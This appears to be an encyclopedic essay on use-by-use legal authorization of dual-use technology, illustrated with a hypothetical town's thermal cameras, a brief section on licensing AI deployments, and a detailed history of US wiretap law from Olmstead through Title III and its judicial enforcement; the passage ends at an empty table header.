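# Use-by-use legal authorization as an alternative to banning dual-use technology

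## What use-by-use authorization means

Under use-by-use authorization, a statute forbids the use of a dual-use technology, meaning one with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses, except with permission granted through a procedure the statute sets up. The best-known American example is wiretapping. Since 1968, federal law has generally required police to get a judge's order before listening in on a telephone line, and a judge may issue one only for crimes on a list. Legislatures have since applied versions of the idea to drones and facial recognition, and since 2023 lawmakers and researchers have proposed several kinds of licences for the most capable AI systems.

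Suppose a town is deciding what to do about thermal cameras. A thermal camera detects heat instead of light, so a search party can use one to find a lost child in a dark wood. An officer on the pavement can use the same camera to see how many people are standing in a back garden at midnight, and to guess from warm patches on a wall which rooms of the house are in use.

### Bans, moratoria and licences

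If the town passed a blanket ban, nobody who works for it could use a thermal camera for any purpose, and nobody could apply for permission. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or after a specified event. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) gives a corporate example of each: Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell it to them until the United States had a strong national law.

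The town could instead license the product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation. A company has to show through testing that its product is safe before a regulator lets it sell the product, as American regulators require for aircraft and drugs. This kind of approval would establish that the camera works and won't catch fire, but the buyer could still point it at anything. Licensing the person leaves the same gap, just as a driving licence determines who may drive but not where they go.

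A rule can also permit everything except certain listed uses. Many AI developers attach such rules to their models as contract terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) examined 308 licences made with an online generator; more than half covered models, and users chose more restrictions for models than for source code. Under such a rule, someone may go ahead with a purpose the drafters never thought of. Use-by-use authorization instead has a positive list, which names the purposes for which a use may get permission. Someone with a new purpose must first persuade the legislature to add it.

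People often call all of this "use-based regulation", a looser term. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many use-based regimes act before any harm occurs, and cites the fundamental rights impact assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. That assessment must be done before the system is used, but it isn't authorization, because the organization writes it itself and nobody has to approve it.

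In ordinary administrative law, use-by-use authorization most closely resembles the permit. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits between exemption (no permission needed) and prohibition (no permission available). They define a permit as permission that an agency grants at its discretion, under a statute and subject to court review, to do something the statute would otherwise prohibit. Use-by-use authorization works the same way, except that the decision-maker may also be a judge or an elected council, and the permission always attaches to a use.

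A legal system can use both bans and authorization rules. American police generally need a warrant to search a home, but six states ban "no-knock" warrants, which let officers enter unannounced.

### The six parts of an authorization law

Say the town decides to allow thermal cameras for missing-person searches only. Its law needs six parts.

1. **Whom it binds.** The law covers every town department and any contractor working for one. It does not cover the county sheriff or private residents.
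2. **The positive list.** It has one entry: finding a person whom someone has reported missing.
3. **The gatekeeper**, the judge, agency, council or official who grants or refuses permission. Here it is the magistrate on duty, who has no stake in the search and can say no.
4. **The conditions on each use.** A permission names the missing person and the area, and runs for twelve hours. The search team deletes every image that doesn't show the person within a week, and nobody may use the images for anything else.
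5. **Records and public reports.** The team logs each time it switches the camera on. Every January the town clerk publishes the number of requests, refusals and searches, and how many people the searches found.
6. **The penalty for breach.** Courts refuse evidence from an unlawful use, residents can sue the town for damages, and an officer who knowingly breaks the rules pays a fine.

Friedman, in *Private Data/Public Regulation*, draws a similar list from American constitutional cases about government collection of personal information. Before collecting, a government needs authorization by statute, a legitimate purpose, limits that minimize collection, safeguards on access, and a way for people to challenge the collection in court. His five requirements include neither a public report nor a penalty, though he lists auditing among the matters that legislation should settle. Court review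 can fill some of that gap, but only for people who find out that the police hold data on them. The town's resident in her garden at midnight can't sue over a camera she never saw, so the fifth part matters as much as the sixth.

### Approvals, exceptions and workarounds

Requiring the magistrate to decide on each search separately is case-by-case approval. After a winter of late-night calls, the council may prefer a standing permission, which covers a whole class of uses without a separate decision on each. For example, it could let any rescue team use the camera to look for any missing person. Biber and Ruhl call these two forms specific and general permits. They recommend general permits where the risk of harm is low and the uses are similar, specific permits where the risk is high and the uses differ, and something in between for mixed cases. By that test, the town could sensibly issue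 a standing permission for searches over woods and moorland, but still require the magistrate's approval for searches over streets, where the camera passes over people's gardens.

Case-by-case approval takes time and paperwork. Some of that work is the same for every applicant, so it burdens small applicants most. Standing permission avoids most of that work, but an agency that requires no notice doesn't know who is acting under it. Critics of the general permits that the US government issues under the Clean Water Act complained that the government could no longer easily identify and prosecute violations.

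An exception goes further than a standing permission because it allows the use without the approval the law otherwise requires. Biber and Ruhl note that an agency that has issued a general permit can still require closer review of a particular project that raises concerns, but it cannot do so for a project that the statute exempts.

Suppose the council adds an exception for immediate danger to life, so that officers can search for a child in a freezing river while the magistrate is asleep. The exception is hard to object to, but it lets the officer on the spot decide what counts as danger. In the first year, officers use it to look for a burglar who ran off, since he might have a knife. In the second, they use it to scan houses for the heat of cannabis lamps, since the wiring might start a fire that kills the neighbours. Each claim is arguable, and no magistrate hears any of them. Meanwhile,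 the positive list still has its single entry, and the January report shows a handful of requests, all for missing people. The council could fix this by requiring officers to log every emergency use, bring it to the magistrate within a day, and delete the images if the magistrate disagrees.

A workaround leaves the law unchanged and gets the result from someone the law does not bind. For example, the police might ask sheriff's deputies to use their own thermal camera, or buy images from a loft insulation company that flies a drone over the whole town every winter to find leaky roofs. Neither arrangement breaks the law, because no town department has operated a camera.

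This also happens in real places. Friedman describes a commercial database of more than 500 billion vehicle location records. Its owner collects some of the records from number-plate readers on repossession trucks and makes the database available to police. The US Constitution puts few limits on what the government may obtain from private companies. Police departments have also got round state laws on DNA databases by building local ones. To prevent this in the invented town, the first part of its law would have to forbid officials both to make thermal images and to obtain them from anyone else.

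### The case for authorization

The most obvious argument for authorization is that it keeps the technology's benefits. The Washington Examiner's *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it* uses the town's own example of missing children and lost adults with dementia. Police could find them with facial recognition, but under a ban would have to search without it. The Century Foundation likewise regards limits on facial recognition as a reasonable middle ground that prevents abuse and leaves police the uses most people support.

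The second argument is that requiring authorization makes the police, rather than legislators, act first. Legislators gain little by regulating the police, Friedman observes, because they anger police and prosecutors' lobbies and risk being called soft on crime. So when police surveillance is allowed by default, legislators do nothing and it continues. Friedman (2022), in *Lawless Surveillance*, wants courts to reverse the default for mass collection of personal data, so that police may collect nothing until a legislature has passed rules. The police then have a reason to go to the legislature themselves, and must publicly name the purposes they want authorized.

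Authorization also leaves a record. Friedman complains that police defend number-plate readers with anecdotes about cases the readers helped solve, and that nobody measures how often this happens. The town's January report would give the number of people found and the number of searches it took. Auditors can also use records to find misuse. A legislative audit in Minnesota found that over half of the 11,000 law enforcement personnel who searched the state's driver database had made questionable searches, a finding that would have been impossible without a record of the searches.

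### The case against it

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that procedure itself is the problem. American privacy law depends on what people reasonably expect, and people get used to being watched, particularly when each new kind of watching is small and seems harmless. Judges and legislators then approve the next proposal because it goes only a little further than what people are used to. No single step looks like a mistake, and nothing in the process sets a limit. They argue that warrants and consent forms speed this up by giving the impression that surveillance is acceptable as long as someone has followed the right steps. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, extends the point to uses that seem benign. It would apply to the town's thermal cameras. After ten years of using them to bring children home safely, it would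 be much easier to propose using them to catch burglars.

Better technology doesn't solve this problem. Selinger and Hartzog argue that accurate facial recognition may be more dangerous than the faulty kind, because officials will want to use it more often. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want to ban outright activities "that no amount of procedure can justify". They concede that bans are inflexible and politically difficult, and that some of the practices they would ban are useful. In the town, a ban would also rule out using the technology to help the child in the wood.

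A related criticism is that the list of permitted uses grows. Scholars call this function creep, which *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data system properly does. A positive list should help, since adding an entry takes a public vote. But a legislature can add modest entries one at a time until the list covers most of what the ban was meant to stop. Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019) make this complaint about American wiretap law in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*, saying that it "legitimized and normalized" wiretapping. Growth alone doesn't prove them right, because a legislature that debates and approves a new purpose is doing what supporters of authorization promised. It matters more whether the new entries are as serious as the old ones, and whether anyone looked at the record before adding them.

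Whoever authorizes each use may rarely refuse. The best figures come from ordinary search warrants. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a study in the *Harvard Law Review*, covers 33,465 applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and over 98% in the end. The median time from opening an application to sending back a decision was three minutes, and judges answered one in ten within a minute. The approval rate alone doesn't show that judges are lax, because officers who know that a judge will read the application may bring only their good cases. That explanation doesn't account as easily for the short review times. After allowing for length and complexity, the study concludes that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. Still, not every judge simply signed, since a few applications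 went through several revisions and some judges were fifteen or twenty percentage points more likely to approve than colleagues in the same district.

Some critics worry instead that permits give the state too much power. The legal scholar Richard Epstein made this objection in the 1990s, arguing that an official can withhold permission or attach terms to it. Ruhl and Biber (2014), in the longer article behind their 2016 piece, agree that the power is enormous. Under the same statute, a magistrate might approve every application or an official might demand unfair concessions from applicants. The outcome depends a good deal on the conditions, the records and the right of appeal.

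Friedman and Hartzog agree that surveillance should not begin until a law authorizes it. They disagree about what happens after a legislature passes a careful statute. Friedman expects the statute to keep use within limits that voters have chosen, while Hartzog expects it to create habits and equipment that will push use past those limits. Both predictions are about the effects of such laws over decades, and wiretapping allows the longest test of them, with more than half a century of orders under one statute.

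### Terms for AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Deployment means putting a model to work, for instance in a hospital's records system or a public chatbot, and one model can have thousands of deployments. Per-use licensing would apply use-by-use authorization to these deployments, with each licence covering a stated use of a model rather than the model itself. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) states the question such a licence answers: "is this AI allowed to operate here, for this purpose, under these conditions?" Approval regulation, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes it, would instead require approval at earlier stages, namely training, release of the weights,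 and the opening of remote access to a model on the developer's computers.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model outside the developer's control. Developers can attach a licence to the download, but *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that customized licences can be difficult to enforce. A gatekeeper who must authorize each use faces even greater difficulty, because a user with a copy on a private computer has no practical need to ask permission.

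## 1928 to 1968: from a wiretapping ban to a warrant law

The United States tried banning wiretaps before it tried authorizing them. From 1934 to 1968, a federal statute prohibited wiretapping in seemingly absolute terms and offered no procedure for seeking permission, although some states let their own judges authorize taps. Federal agents kept tapping telephones for nearly all of that time.

This had a precedent in New York, which outlawed wiretapping in 1895. Some twenty years later, a state legislative committee found that police were wiretapping anyway, with the telephone company's help.

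### Olmstead and the ban of 1934

At first, each federal department made its own rule on wiretapping. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone forbade it in the Justice Department, and the manual of the department's Bureau of Investigation, which later became the FBI, listed it with entrapment under "unethical tactics". Stone's order did not apply to the Treasury, whose Bureau of Prohibition tapped bootleggers' lines freely.

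*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) arose from a Treasury case against a bootlegging gang on Puget Sound. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that agents who tapped a line without entering anyone's property had not carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Justice Brandeis wrote in dissent that tapping one man's telephone means tapping everyone he calls and everyone who calls him. The majority invited Congress to make intercepted messages "inadmissible in evidence" if it disliked the result.

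Bills to prohibit wiretapping failed in 1929 and 1931. Meanwhile the Bureau of Prohibition had moved to the Justice Department, which left Attorney General William Mitchell with one bureau that tapped wires and another that was not allowed to. According to the Church Committee's *Warrantless FBI Electronic Surveillance* (1976), part of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, he let both tap with senior approval. At first agents could tap only syndicated bootleggers. By December 1931 they could tap in any "exceptional cases where the crimes are substantial and serious", if the targets were "of the criminal type". This was case-by-case approval of a kind, but no statute provided for it, and the approving officials worked for the department that wanted the taps.

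Congress legislated on wiretapping in 1934, apparently without much thought about police. The Communications Act set up the Federal Communications Commission, and the committee reports focus on the transfer of powers to the new agency. Section 605 provided that "no person" could, without the sender's consent, "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its existence or contents to anyone. A wilful violation was a crime. Later disputes centered on whether "person" included government agents and whether "and" meant that interception without disclosure was legal.

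### What the courts excluded

The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the word "person" in the Communications Act's wiretapping ban in *Nardone v. United States* (1937). Frank Nardone and three others had gone on trial for smuggling alcohol, and Time's *Boards & Bureaus* reported that an investigator put excerpts from 72 tapped conversations into the record. The government argued that Congress could not have meant to hamper its own detectives. Seven justices held that "no person" included federal agents and that reciting a conversation in court was divulging it. The Act let telephone company employees disclose messages in answer to a subpoena but gave interceptors no such exception. The majority left the question of whether agents should be allowed to tap to Congress, which might have preferred letting some offenders escape to permitting wiretaps. Justice Sutherland, dissenting, thought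 the ruling would let criminals plan kidnappings and murders by telephone, knowing that no officer could repeat their words in court.

Prosecutors then tried using the taps to find leads while leaving the recordings out of the trial. When Nardone's case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1939, the Court barred this too. A defendant who proved that agents had tapped him unlawfully could try to show that a substantial part of the case against him was "a fruit of the poisonous tree", and the government could answer that its proof had an independent origin.

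### What the Justice Department allowed

The department read these rulings narrowly. It held that section 605 made it a crime to intercept *and* divulge, so an agent who listened and told only his superiors had committed no offence. Attorney General Robert Jackson told a member of Congress in March 1941 that anyone could tap a wire "with no risk of penalty" and act on what he heard, provided he did not divulge it. His successor, Francis Biddle, defended the theory at a press conference later that year, after the labour leader Harry Bridges discovered that he was under surveillance. Biddle told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that the courts had never defined divulging, and that until they did he would not count a report to a superior officer as divulging.

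Jackson had taken a stricter line the year before. On March 15, 1940, he prohibited all FBI wiretapping and restored the old manual entry on unethical tactics. In practice, the ban lasted about two months. In a confidential memorandum of May 21, President Franklin Roosevelt agreed with the Court that wiretapping was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights", but was convinced that the justices had never meant to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He authorized Jackson to approve taps on people suspected of subversive activities, including spies, but asked him to keep the taps to a minimum and limit them, as far as possible, to aliens. Jackson's order formally remained in force until 1962, when Attorney General Robert Kennedy withdrew it to match what the FBI had been doing for 22 years.

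Attorney General Levi, in *Prepared Statement of Hon. Edward H. Levi*, gave the Church Committee the FBI's yearly totals in 1975.

| Year | FBI telephone taps | Rule inside the executive branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6 | Jackson's ban, then Roosevelt's exception for subversion and spying |
| 1942 | 304 | Roosevelt's exception |
| 1944 | 517 | Roosevelt's exception |
| 1945 | 519 | Roosevelt's exception |
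| 1949 | 471 | Truman's wider exception of 1946 |
| 1954 | 322 | Truman's exception |
| 1960 | 115 | Truman's exception |
| 1964 | 260 | Truman's exception |
| 1967 | 113 | President Johnson's order of 1965: national security only |

The totals somewhat overstate the number of separate taps, because the FBI counted a tap again if it ran into a new year or if agents removed and reinstalled it. They exclude taps by all other agencies and state police forces.

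Most of the wartime growth fits the purpose Roosevelt gave. The 1946 expansion is harder to defend. Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Truman to renew the 1940 memorandum and quoted from it, but left out the sentence about keeping taps to a minimum and to aliens. He also added two grounds for tapping, cases "vitally affecting the domestic security" and cases where human life was in jeopardy. Truman signed. Four years later an aide noticed the missing sentence and urged him to consider rescinding the directive. Truman never issued the order drafted to restore the original limits, and the Church Committee could not establish why. The committee thought he had meant only to continue Roosevelt's policy. If so, the exception grew because of a misleading letter, and neither Congress nor the courts were in a position to notice.

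Until March 1965, the Attorney General also did not have to review a tap once he had approved it, and some ran for years. Hidden microphones got even less attention, since section 605 covered wire and radio messages but not conversations in a room. In 1954 Attorney General Herbert Brownell let the FBI plant microphones in internal security cases without asking him first, even if it had to trespass, so agents could often plant a bug instead of applying for a tap.

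### The state workaround

New York amended its constitution in 1938 to let judges authorize wiretaps, and federal prosecutors began to use what the state's police overheard. They reasoned that section 605, as the Court had applied it so far, excluded only evidence gathered by federal agents.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Benanti v. United States* (1957) shows how this worked. New York police suspected the Benanti brothers of dealing in narcotics and got a state warrant to tap a bar that one of them frequented. They heard that "eleven pieces" would be moved across the city that night, stopped the car, and found eleven five-gallon cans of untaxed alcohol. That was a federal offence, so they handed the driver and the cans to federal authorities, who prosecuted. The officers had followed New York law, and no federal agent had taken part in the tap.

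The Court threw out the conviction. It reasoned that Congress had plainly forbidden divulging and would have said so if it wanted states to make exceptions. Congress had also turned down several Attorneys General who asked for an exception for federal agents, so it could hardly have meant to give the states one silently. The ruling ended the workaround in federal trials, but an earlier decision still let state courts admit such evidence. In 1967 the Court counted 36 states that prohibited wiretapping, 27 of which permitted some kind of "authorized" interception. In a footnote to *Benanti*, the justices also left open the larger question of whether interception without divulging broke the law, because this case had both.

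### How much these years count against bans

This ban is poor evidence that banning a useful police tool will always fail, because it was never clear that the statute forbade what people feared, which was officials listening to private calls. The department that interpreted the statute in its own favour would also have had to prosecute its own agents for breaking it. Congress knew of this interpretation by 1941 and left the wording unchanged, but the memoranda that widened the exception, and the names of the people tapped, stayed inside the executive branch.

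The ban had some force where it was clear. Nardone and Benanti both won reversals, and because courts excluded wiretap evidence, the Justice Department kept going back to Congress, as Friedman's argument about defaults would predict. Roosevelt and Jackson backed bills in 1941, and Attorney General Howard McGrath recommended one in 1952. Brownell pressed hardest, in 1954, for a law that would make national security taps admissible without a judge's order. He wanted to control the decision himself and warned that a clerk, stenographer or bailiff might leak an application to a court. The House of Representatives amended his bill to require a warrant, the department withheld its support, and the Senate never formally took it up. The department wanted a statute because it could not use taps in court without one, but it did not think it needed one to keep wiretapping.

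A tighter statute would have removed the loophole, but it would still have had to withstand Roosevelt's claim in 1940, as German armies were overrunning France, that a general rule could not have been meant to cover national defence. Every later president up to 1968 kept some version of his exception. Anyone who proposes a ban has to explain what happens when a government makes that claim, and there is no example from the wiretapping years of such a claim being refused.

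President Johnson ordered federal agencies in June 1965 to stop tapping telephones except in national security investigations. FBI taps fell from 260 in 1964 to 113 in 1967, but the order was probably not the only cause. A Senate subcommittee was investigating eavesdropping by federal agencies at the time, and Hoover, worried that the investigation might reach the FBI, told his officials to halve the number of taps and bugs. Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach, Hoover's superior, was less worried. In September 1965 he wrote to Hoover about national security cases, "I will continue to approve all such requests in the future."

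### 1967: a bill to ban, and a ruling on warrants

By then the public was alarmed too. *The Eavesdroppers*, a best-seller of 1959, had described telephone companies in Boston, Chicago and New Orleans secretly arranging taps for the police. In his State of the Union address in January 1967, Johnson called for outlawing all wiretapping, public and private, except when national security was at stake. His administration then proposed the Right of Privacy Act, which would have bound state police as well as federal agents. As Granick and colleagues recount, even the American Civil Liberties Union had "strong reservations" because of the security exception. A spokesman warned that a court might treat a strike by lorry drivers or steelworkers as a threat to national security.

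That June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Berger v. New York*. A bar owner had complained that officials of the State Liquor Authority raided him for refusing to pay a bribe. Based on conversations he secretly recorded, a judge let investigators bug a lawyer's office for sixty days, then a second office. Prosecutors used the recordings to convict Ralph Berger as a go-between. New York's law required a judge's approval, which the Court accepted as meeting one requirement of the Fourth Amendment. But the Court struck the law down because of the kind of orders it let judges sign. The opinion compared the statute with an order the Court had approved in *Osborn* in 1966, which let a witness carry a hidden recorder to a meeting with a lawyer he had accused of bribing jurors.

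| | New York's statute | The order in *Osborn* |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Any crime; no need to name one | One specific offence, set out in a detailed sworn statement |
| What officers could record | Everything the named person, or anyone else in range, might say | A described type of conversation |
| Duration | Up to two months, around the clock | One limited intrusion |
| Renewal | If "in the public interest" | A new order, on fresh evidence |
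| When to stop | The officer decided | Once officers had what the order described |
| Report to the judge | None | Required |

New York's statute had another defect. A wiretap cannot work if police announce it, but the law did not require them to show any special reason for skipping the notice that normally comes with a search.

The justices were also not persuaded that police needed eavesdropping. They had found no statistics on the use of bugs against organized crime. A poll of New York prosecutors for 1942 to 1954 suggested that nearly half of authorized taps concerned larceny, extortion, coercion and blackmail, with about a tenth each for bribery and organized gambling. The poll is old and covers only taps, so it does not settle whether taps mattered in major cases. Justice Douglas joined the ruling but compared a bug to an invisible policeman in the home, and he thought no warrant, however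 precise, could make it lawful.

*Osborn* had shown that a judge could approve a hidden recorder. *Katz v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in December 1967, made a judge's approval necessary. FBI agents had fixed a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth to catch a man placing bets. They switched it on only when he was inside, and made six recordings of about three minutes each. The Court dropped the rule from *Olmstead* that only a physical intrusion counts as a search, and it remarked that a judge could properly have authorized such careful surveillance. But it reversed the conviction because the agents had set these limits themselves. No judge had weighed their evidence beforehand, no order had limited the surveillance, and nobody had required them to report afterwards. A footnote left open whether the same requirement applied in national security cases.

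### The compromise of 1968

Granick and colleagues call these rulings, in effect, a blueprint for Congress. The safeguards did come from the rulings, but the idea of a warrant law predated them. G. Robert Blakey, a law professor, had drafted a statute for the President's crime commission, and Senator McClellan introduced a bill in January 1967, the same month as Johnson's speech. Under both proposals, senior Justice Department officials would have applied to a federal judge for an order. *Uncle Sam Is On The Line* (Kalar, Cohen and Shifman, 2018) traces that arrangement from the Blakey draft through several bills into the final Act. *Berger* and *Katz* then made clear what an application had to tell the judge and what limits the order had to set. Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 included these requirements, along with a list of crimes for which officials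 could seek an order.

Supporters of the law argued mainly that police needed wiretaps to fight organized crime. The President's commission had said that mobsters used the telephone freely because federal law kept wiretap evidence out of court, and it called the situation "intolerable". Frank Hogan, the Manhattan district attorney, had told senators in 1962 that without wiretaps his office could not have convicted top underworld figures, and he named nine of them. The Senate report listed two purposes for the Act, protecting the privacy of conversations and setting uniform conditions for intercepting them. On this view, the Act tightened the law because it outlawed private eavesdropping and put police wiretaps under a judge's supervision.

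Senators Hart and Long answered that the bill would "legitimize" a police practice that the courts had banned. They were right that the courts had barred wiretap evidence from federal trials, but the FBI had still placed 113 taps the previous year without asking a judge. Supporters were comparing Title III with the wiretapping that already went on, while opponents were comparing it with a ban that Johnson had proposed but Congress had not passed.

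Roosevelt's exception survived Title III. The law provided that nothing in it or in the 1934 Act limited the President's constitutional power to protect the country against foreign attack, espionage, overthrow by force, or "any other clear and present danger" to the government. According to Levi, Hart objected to the proviso, especially its last phrase. The proviso left open whether the President had this power and how far it extended. The Justice Department took it as permission to continue wiretapping without warrants for national security, so from 1968 wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases required a judge's approval, while those for national security still required only the Attorney General's.

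## 1968 to 2026: what wiretap warrants allowed and how they were enforced

Title III requires a judge's order that lawyers call a "super-warrant" because it is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. By the end of 2025, judges had reported granting nearly 90,000 of them.

### One application, step by step

If federal agents want to listen to the phone calls of a Denver man they believe is selling fentanyl, a prosecutor drafts the application. According to Connolly (2018), in *You've Taken All You Can Bear*, a senior Justice Department official must approve it and a federal district judge must sign the order. An ordinary search warrant doesn't need approval from headquarters, and a magistrate judge, who ranks below a district judge, can sign it. In a state case, a chief prosecutor such as the district attorney approves the wiretap application instead of the Justice Department.

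The application has to name a predicate offence, meaning a crime on Title III's positive list, and show probable cause to believe that someone is committing that crime and that the tap will produce evidence of it. It also has to show necessity, which means the agents must say which other methods they tried and why those failed, or why such methods would probably fail or be too dangerous. The Denver agents might say that their informer has never met the supplier and that the supplier notices any car that follows him.

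An order lasts up to 30 days. Agents can then apply for extensions of up to 30 days each, and the Act does not limit how many they can get. In Queens, New York, one racketeering wiretap ran for 913 days on 30 extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2015*. The Office collects wiretap figures from judges and prosecutors and reports them to Congress every year.

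While the tap runs, agents must try not to record or keep talk unrelated to the crime, a duty called minimization. If the man's mother rings about a wedding, the agent should stop listening. Within 90 days of the tap ending, the court must tell the man about it, unless a judge agrees to a delay. The judge decides whether to tell the other people on the line. If the agents broke the rules, the man can ask the trial court to suppress the recordings, which keeps them and anything learned from them out of evidence. Anyone who taps unlawfully also risks up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for damages.

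In an emergency, an officer designated by the Attorney General or a chief state prosecutor may start a wiretap without a warrant. The emergency must involve immediate danger of death or serious injury, or a conspiracy that threatens national security or is typical of organized crime. The officer must then apply to a judge within 48 hours, a check that the town with the thermal cameras did not have. If the judge refuses, the recordings are treated as unlawful.

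### The list of crimes

The 1968 list had 24 categories of crime, nearly all clearly linked to national security or organized crime, such as treason or the bribery of witnesses. Congress had amended the list 31 times by 2018, according to Granick and colleagues. By then it included mail fraud, computer fraud, obscenity, theft of medical products, lying on a passport application and failing to appear in court.

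In the USA PATRIOT Act, passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added computer fraud and several terrorism offences to the list of crimes that can justify a wiretap. It added theft of medical products in 2012, after gangs robbed drug warehouses. Failing to appear in court, which is also on the list, has no obvious link to either of the original aims.

The largest expansion came in 1986, when the Electronic Communications Privacy Act extended Title III to electronic messages such as email. A federal judge may authorize interception of these messages for evidence of any federal felony, not only the crimes on the positive list. The list therefore still limits taps on phone calls, but it does very little to limit interception of the written messages that have replaced many of those calls.

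Adding crimes to the list does not seem to have changed much about what police tap for. Gambling and drugs were the leading subjects in 1969, and drugs have made up roughly 50% to 80% of wiretaps since 1987. In 2015, drugs were the most serious crime named in 3,292 of 4,148 authorized wiretaps. Gambling accounted for 33 and bribery for 14. Most of the crimes that Congress added after 1968 would fall under "other or unspecified", which accounted for 369. So the growth in wiretapping came mainly from more drug wiretaps, which the law had allowed from the start.

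### How the courts read the conditions

The Supreme Court remarked in 1974 that the necessity rule was meant to stop police from tapping when ordinary methods would do. In the same year the Fifth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, held that the rule's purpose was "simply to inform the issuing judge" of the difficulties with ordinary methods. Other appeals courts read the rule similarly. The Seventh Circuit said in 2003 that it aimed only at "the routine use of wiretaps as an initial step". On these readings, the Denver agents have to show that they seriously considered other methods, but they do not have to try them all. Some applications still fail to meet the rule. In 2007 the Sixth Circuit upheld the suppression of recordings because agents had not shown that they needed the tap.

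The main ruling on minimization is *Scott v. United States* (1978). Agents had listened to virtually all the calls on a suspect's phone, though only 40% of the calls concerned the crime. The defendants argued that the agents had not tried to minimize. The Supreme Court held that the agents' motives did not matter and that judges should ask whether their conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. Two justices dissented, calling the decision part of a "process of myopic, incremental denigration of Title III's safeguards". In another case that year, a New York judge found it unreasonable that agents had recorded a defendant's calls with his wife, his lawyer and his doctor, but held that they had minimized properly overall.

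Minimization works differently for electronic messages. An agent can stop listening to a phone call about a wedding, but cannot know that an email is irrelevant without reading it. So agents collect everything, and a designated officer sorts it afterwards. Granick and colleagues found no authority that settles whether the officer must then delete the irrelevant messages, seal them, or leave them open to later searches.

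Suppression has also narrowed, though unevenly. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that only some violations lead to suppression. In *Giordano*, it threw out recordings because an aide, rather than an official named in the Act, had approved the application. In *Chavez*, decided the same day, it admitted recordings because the right official had approved the application and only the paperwork named the wrong one. Some appeals courts have since applied the exception from ordinary search law for officers who acted in good faith. Others have refused because Congress, not judges, created Title III's suppression rule.

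The most recent Supreme Court ruling, *Dahda v. United States* (2018), also helped prosecutors. A federal judge in Kansas had signed orders with a sentence letting agents intercept calls outside the judge's territory, which the Act did not allow. The justices unanimously admitted the recordings agents made from within Kansas, since the orders would have been valid without the extra sentence. But they rejected the lower court's theory, which would have helped prosecutors more, that a defect on the face of an order is grounds for excluding recordings only if it involves one of Congress's core concerns.

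The Act provides no suppression remedy for electronic messages. Congress left it out in 1986 "as a result of discussions with the Justice Department", according to the Senate report. If agents unlawfully read a defendant's texts, the defendant has to rely on the Fourth Amendment, with its good-faith exception. This may be the most damaging gap in Title III, because suppression was the only penalty that had changed the Justice Department's behaviour before 1968.

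Officials rarely face the other penalties. Good-faith reliance on a court order is a complete defence to both prosecution and damages, so an agent who has an order but ignores minimization runs little risk of either. Granick and colleagues conclude that officials face criminal charges only after blatant abuse, and their example is a prosecutor who forged wiretap orders to spy on a love interest. Victims also have to learn of the wiretap before they can sue. One series of California wiretaps in 2018 picked up messages from 1,739 people, and the authorities had notified 345 of them by the time of the annual report. Others may have received notice later, since judges can postpone it.

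Granick and colleagues describe all this as erosion over time, which fits the good-faith exception and the treatment of electronic messages. But courts were lenient on necessity and minimization almost from the beginning. Their loose readings of those two conditions date from 1974 to 1978, when the statute was less than ten years old.

### How often judges refuse

The yearly figures in *Title III Wiretap Orders*, compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, add up to 73,006 approvals and 44 refusals from 1968 to 2018, or one refusal in about 1,660 applications. Judges refused about one application in 380 up to 1980 and about one in 2,800 from 1981 to 2018. They approved all 6,598 applications from 1989 to 1995. More recently, they refused one in 2014, none in 2015, two in 2016, none in 2017 and two in 2018.

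Title III requires the Administrative Office to tell Congress how many orders judges granted and denied each year. The text of its reports for 2022 to 2025 does not give the number of denials, so readers have to work it out by comparing requests with authorizations in a separate spreadsheet.

As with the Utah search warrants, judges may refuse few wiretap requests only because weak ones never reach them. A federal application passes through several offices first, and a tap costs tens of thousands of dollars, so prosecutors have reason to screen carefully. A judge who dislikes a draft can also ask for a better one, which may not be recorded as a refusal. The Office's table *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519* fits this explanation. In most years from 2005 to 2015, about a fifth of the communications that an average wiretap caught were incriminating, while the number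 of wiretaps more than doubled. If prosecutors had been lowering their standards to get more orders, that share would probably have dropped.

But screening doesn't fully explain why judges refuse so few applications. In 2015 they also granted all 3,297 extensions that officials reported requesting, although by that stage a judge has weeks of results and can ask whether the tap is working. The Office's *Wiretap Report 2016* includes a New York narcotics tap that ran for 434 days, cost almost $3 million, and had led to 15 arrests but no convictions. Some state applications also get much less review than federal ones, because a county prosecutor doesn't need approval from a headquarters. The refusal figures don't separate state judges from federal ones, so they can't show whether the extra review matters, but wiretap judges as a whole refuse applications even less often than the Utah judges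 did.

### Counting the wiretaps

The table gives figures from the Office's reports for 2015, 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Authorized wiretaps | Drugs as the most serious crime | Average cost | Wiretaps with no prosecutor's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
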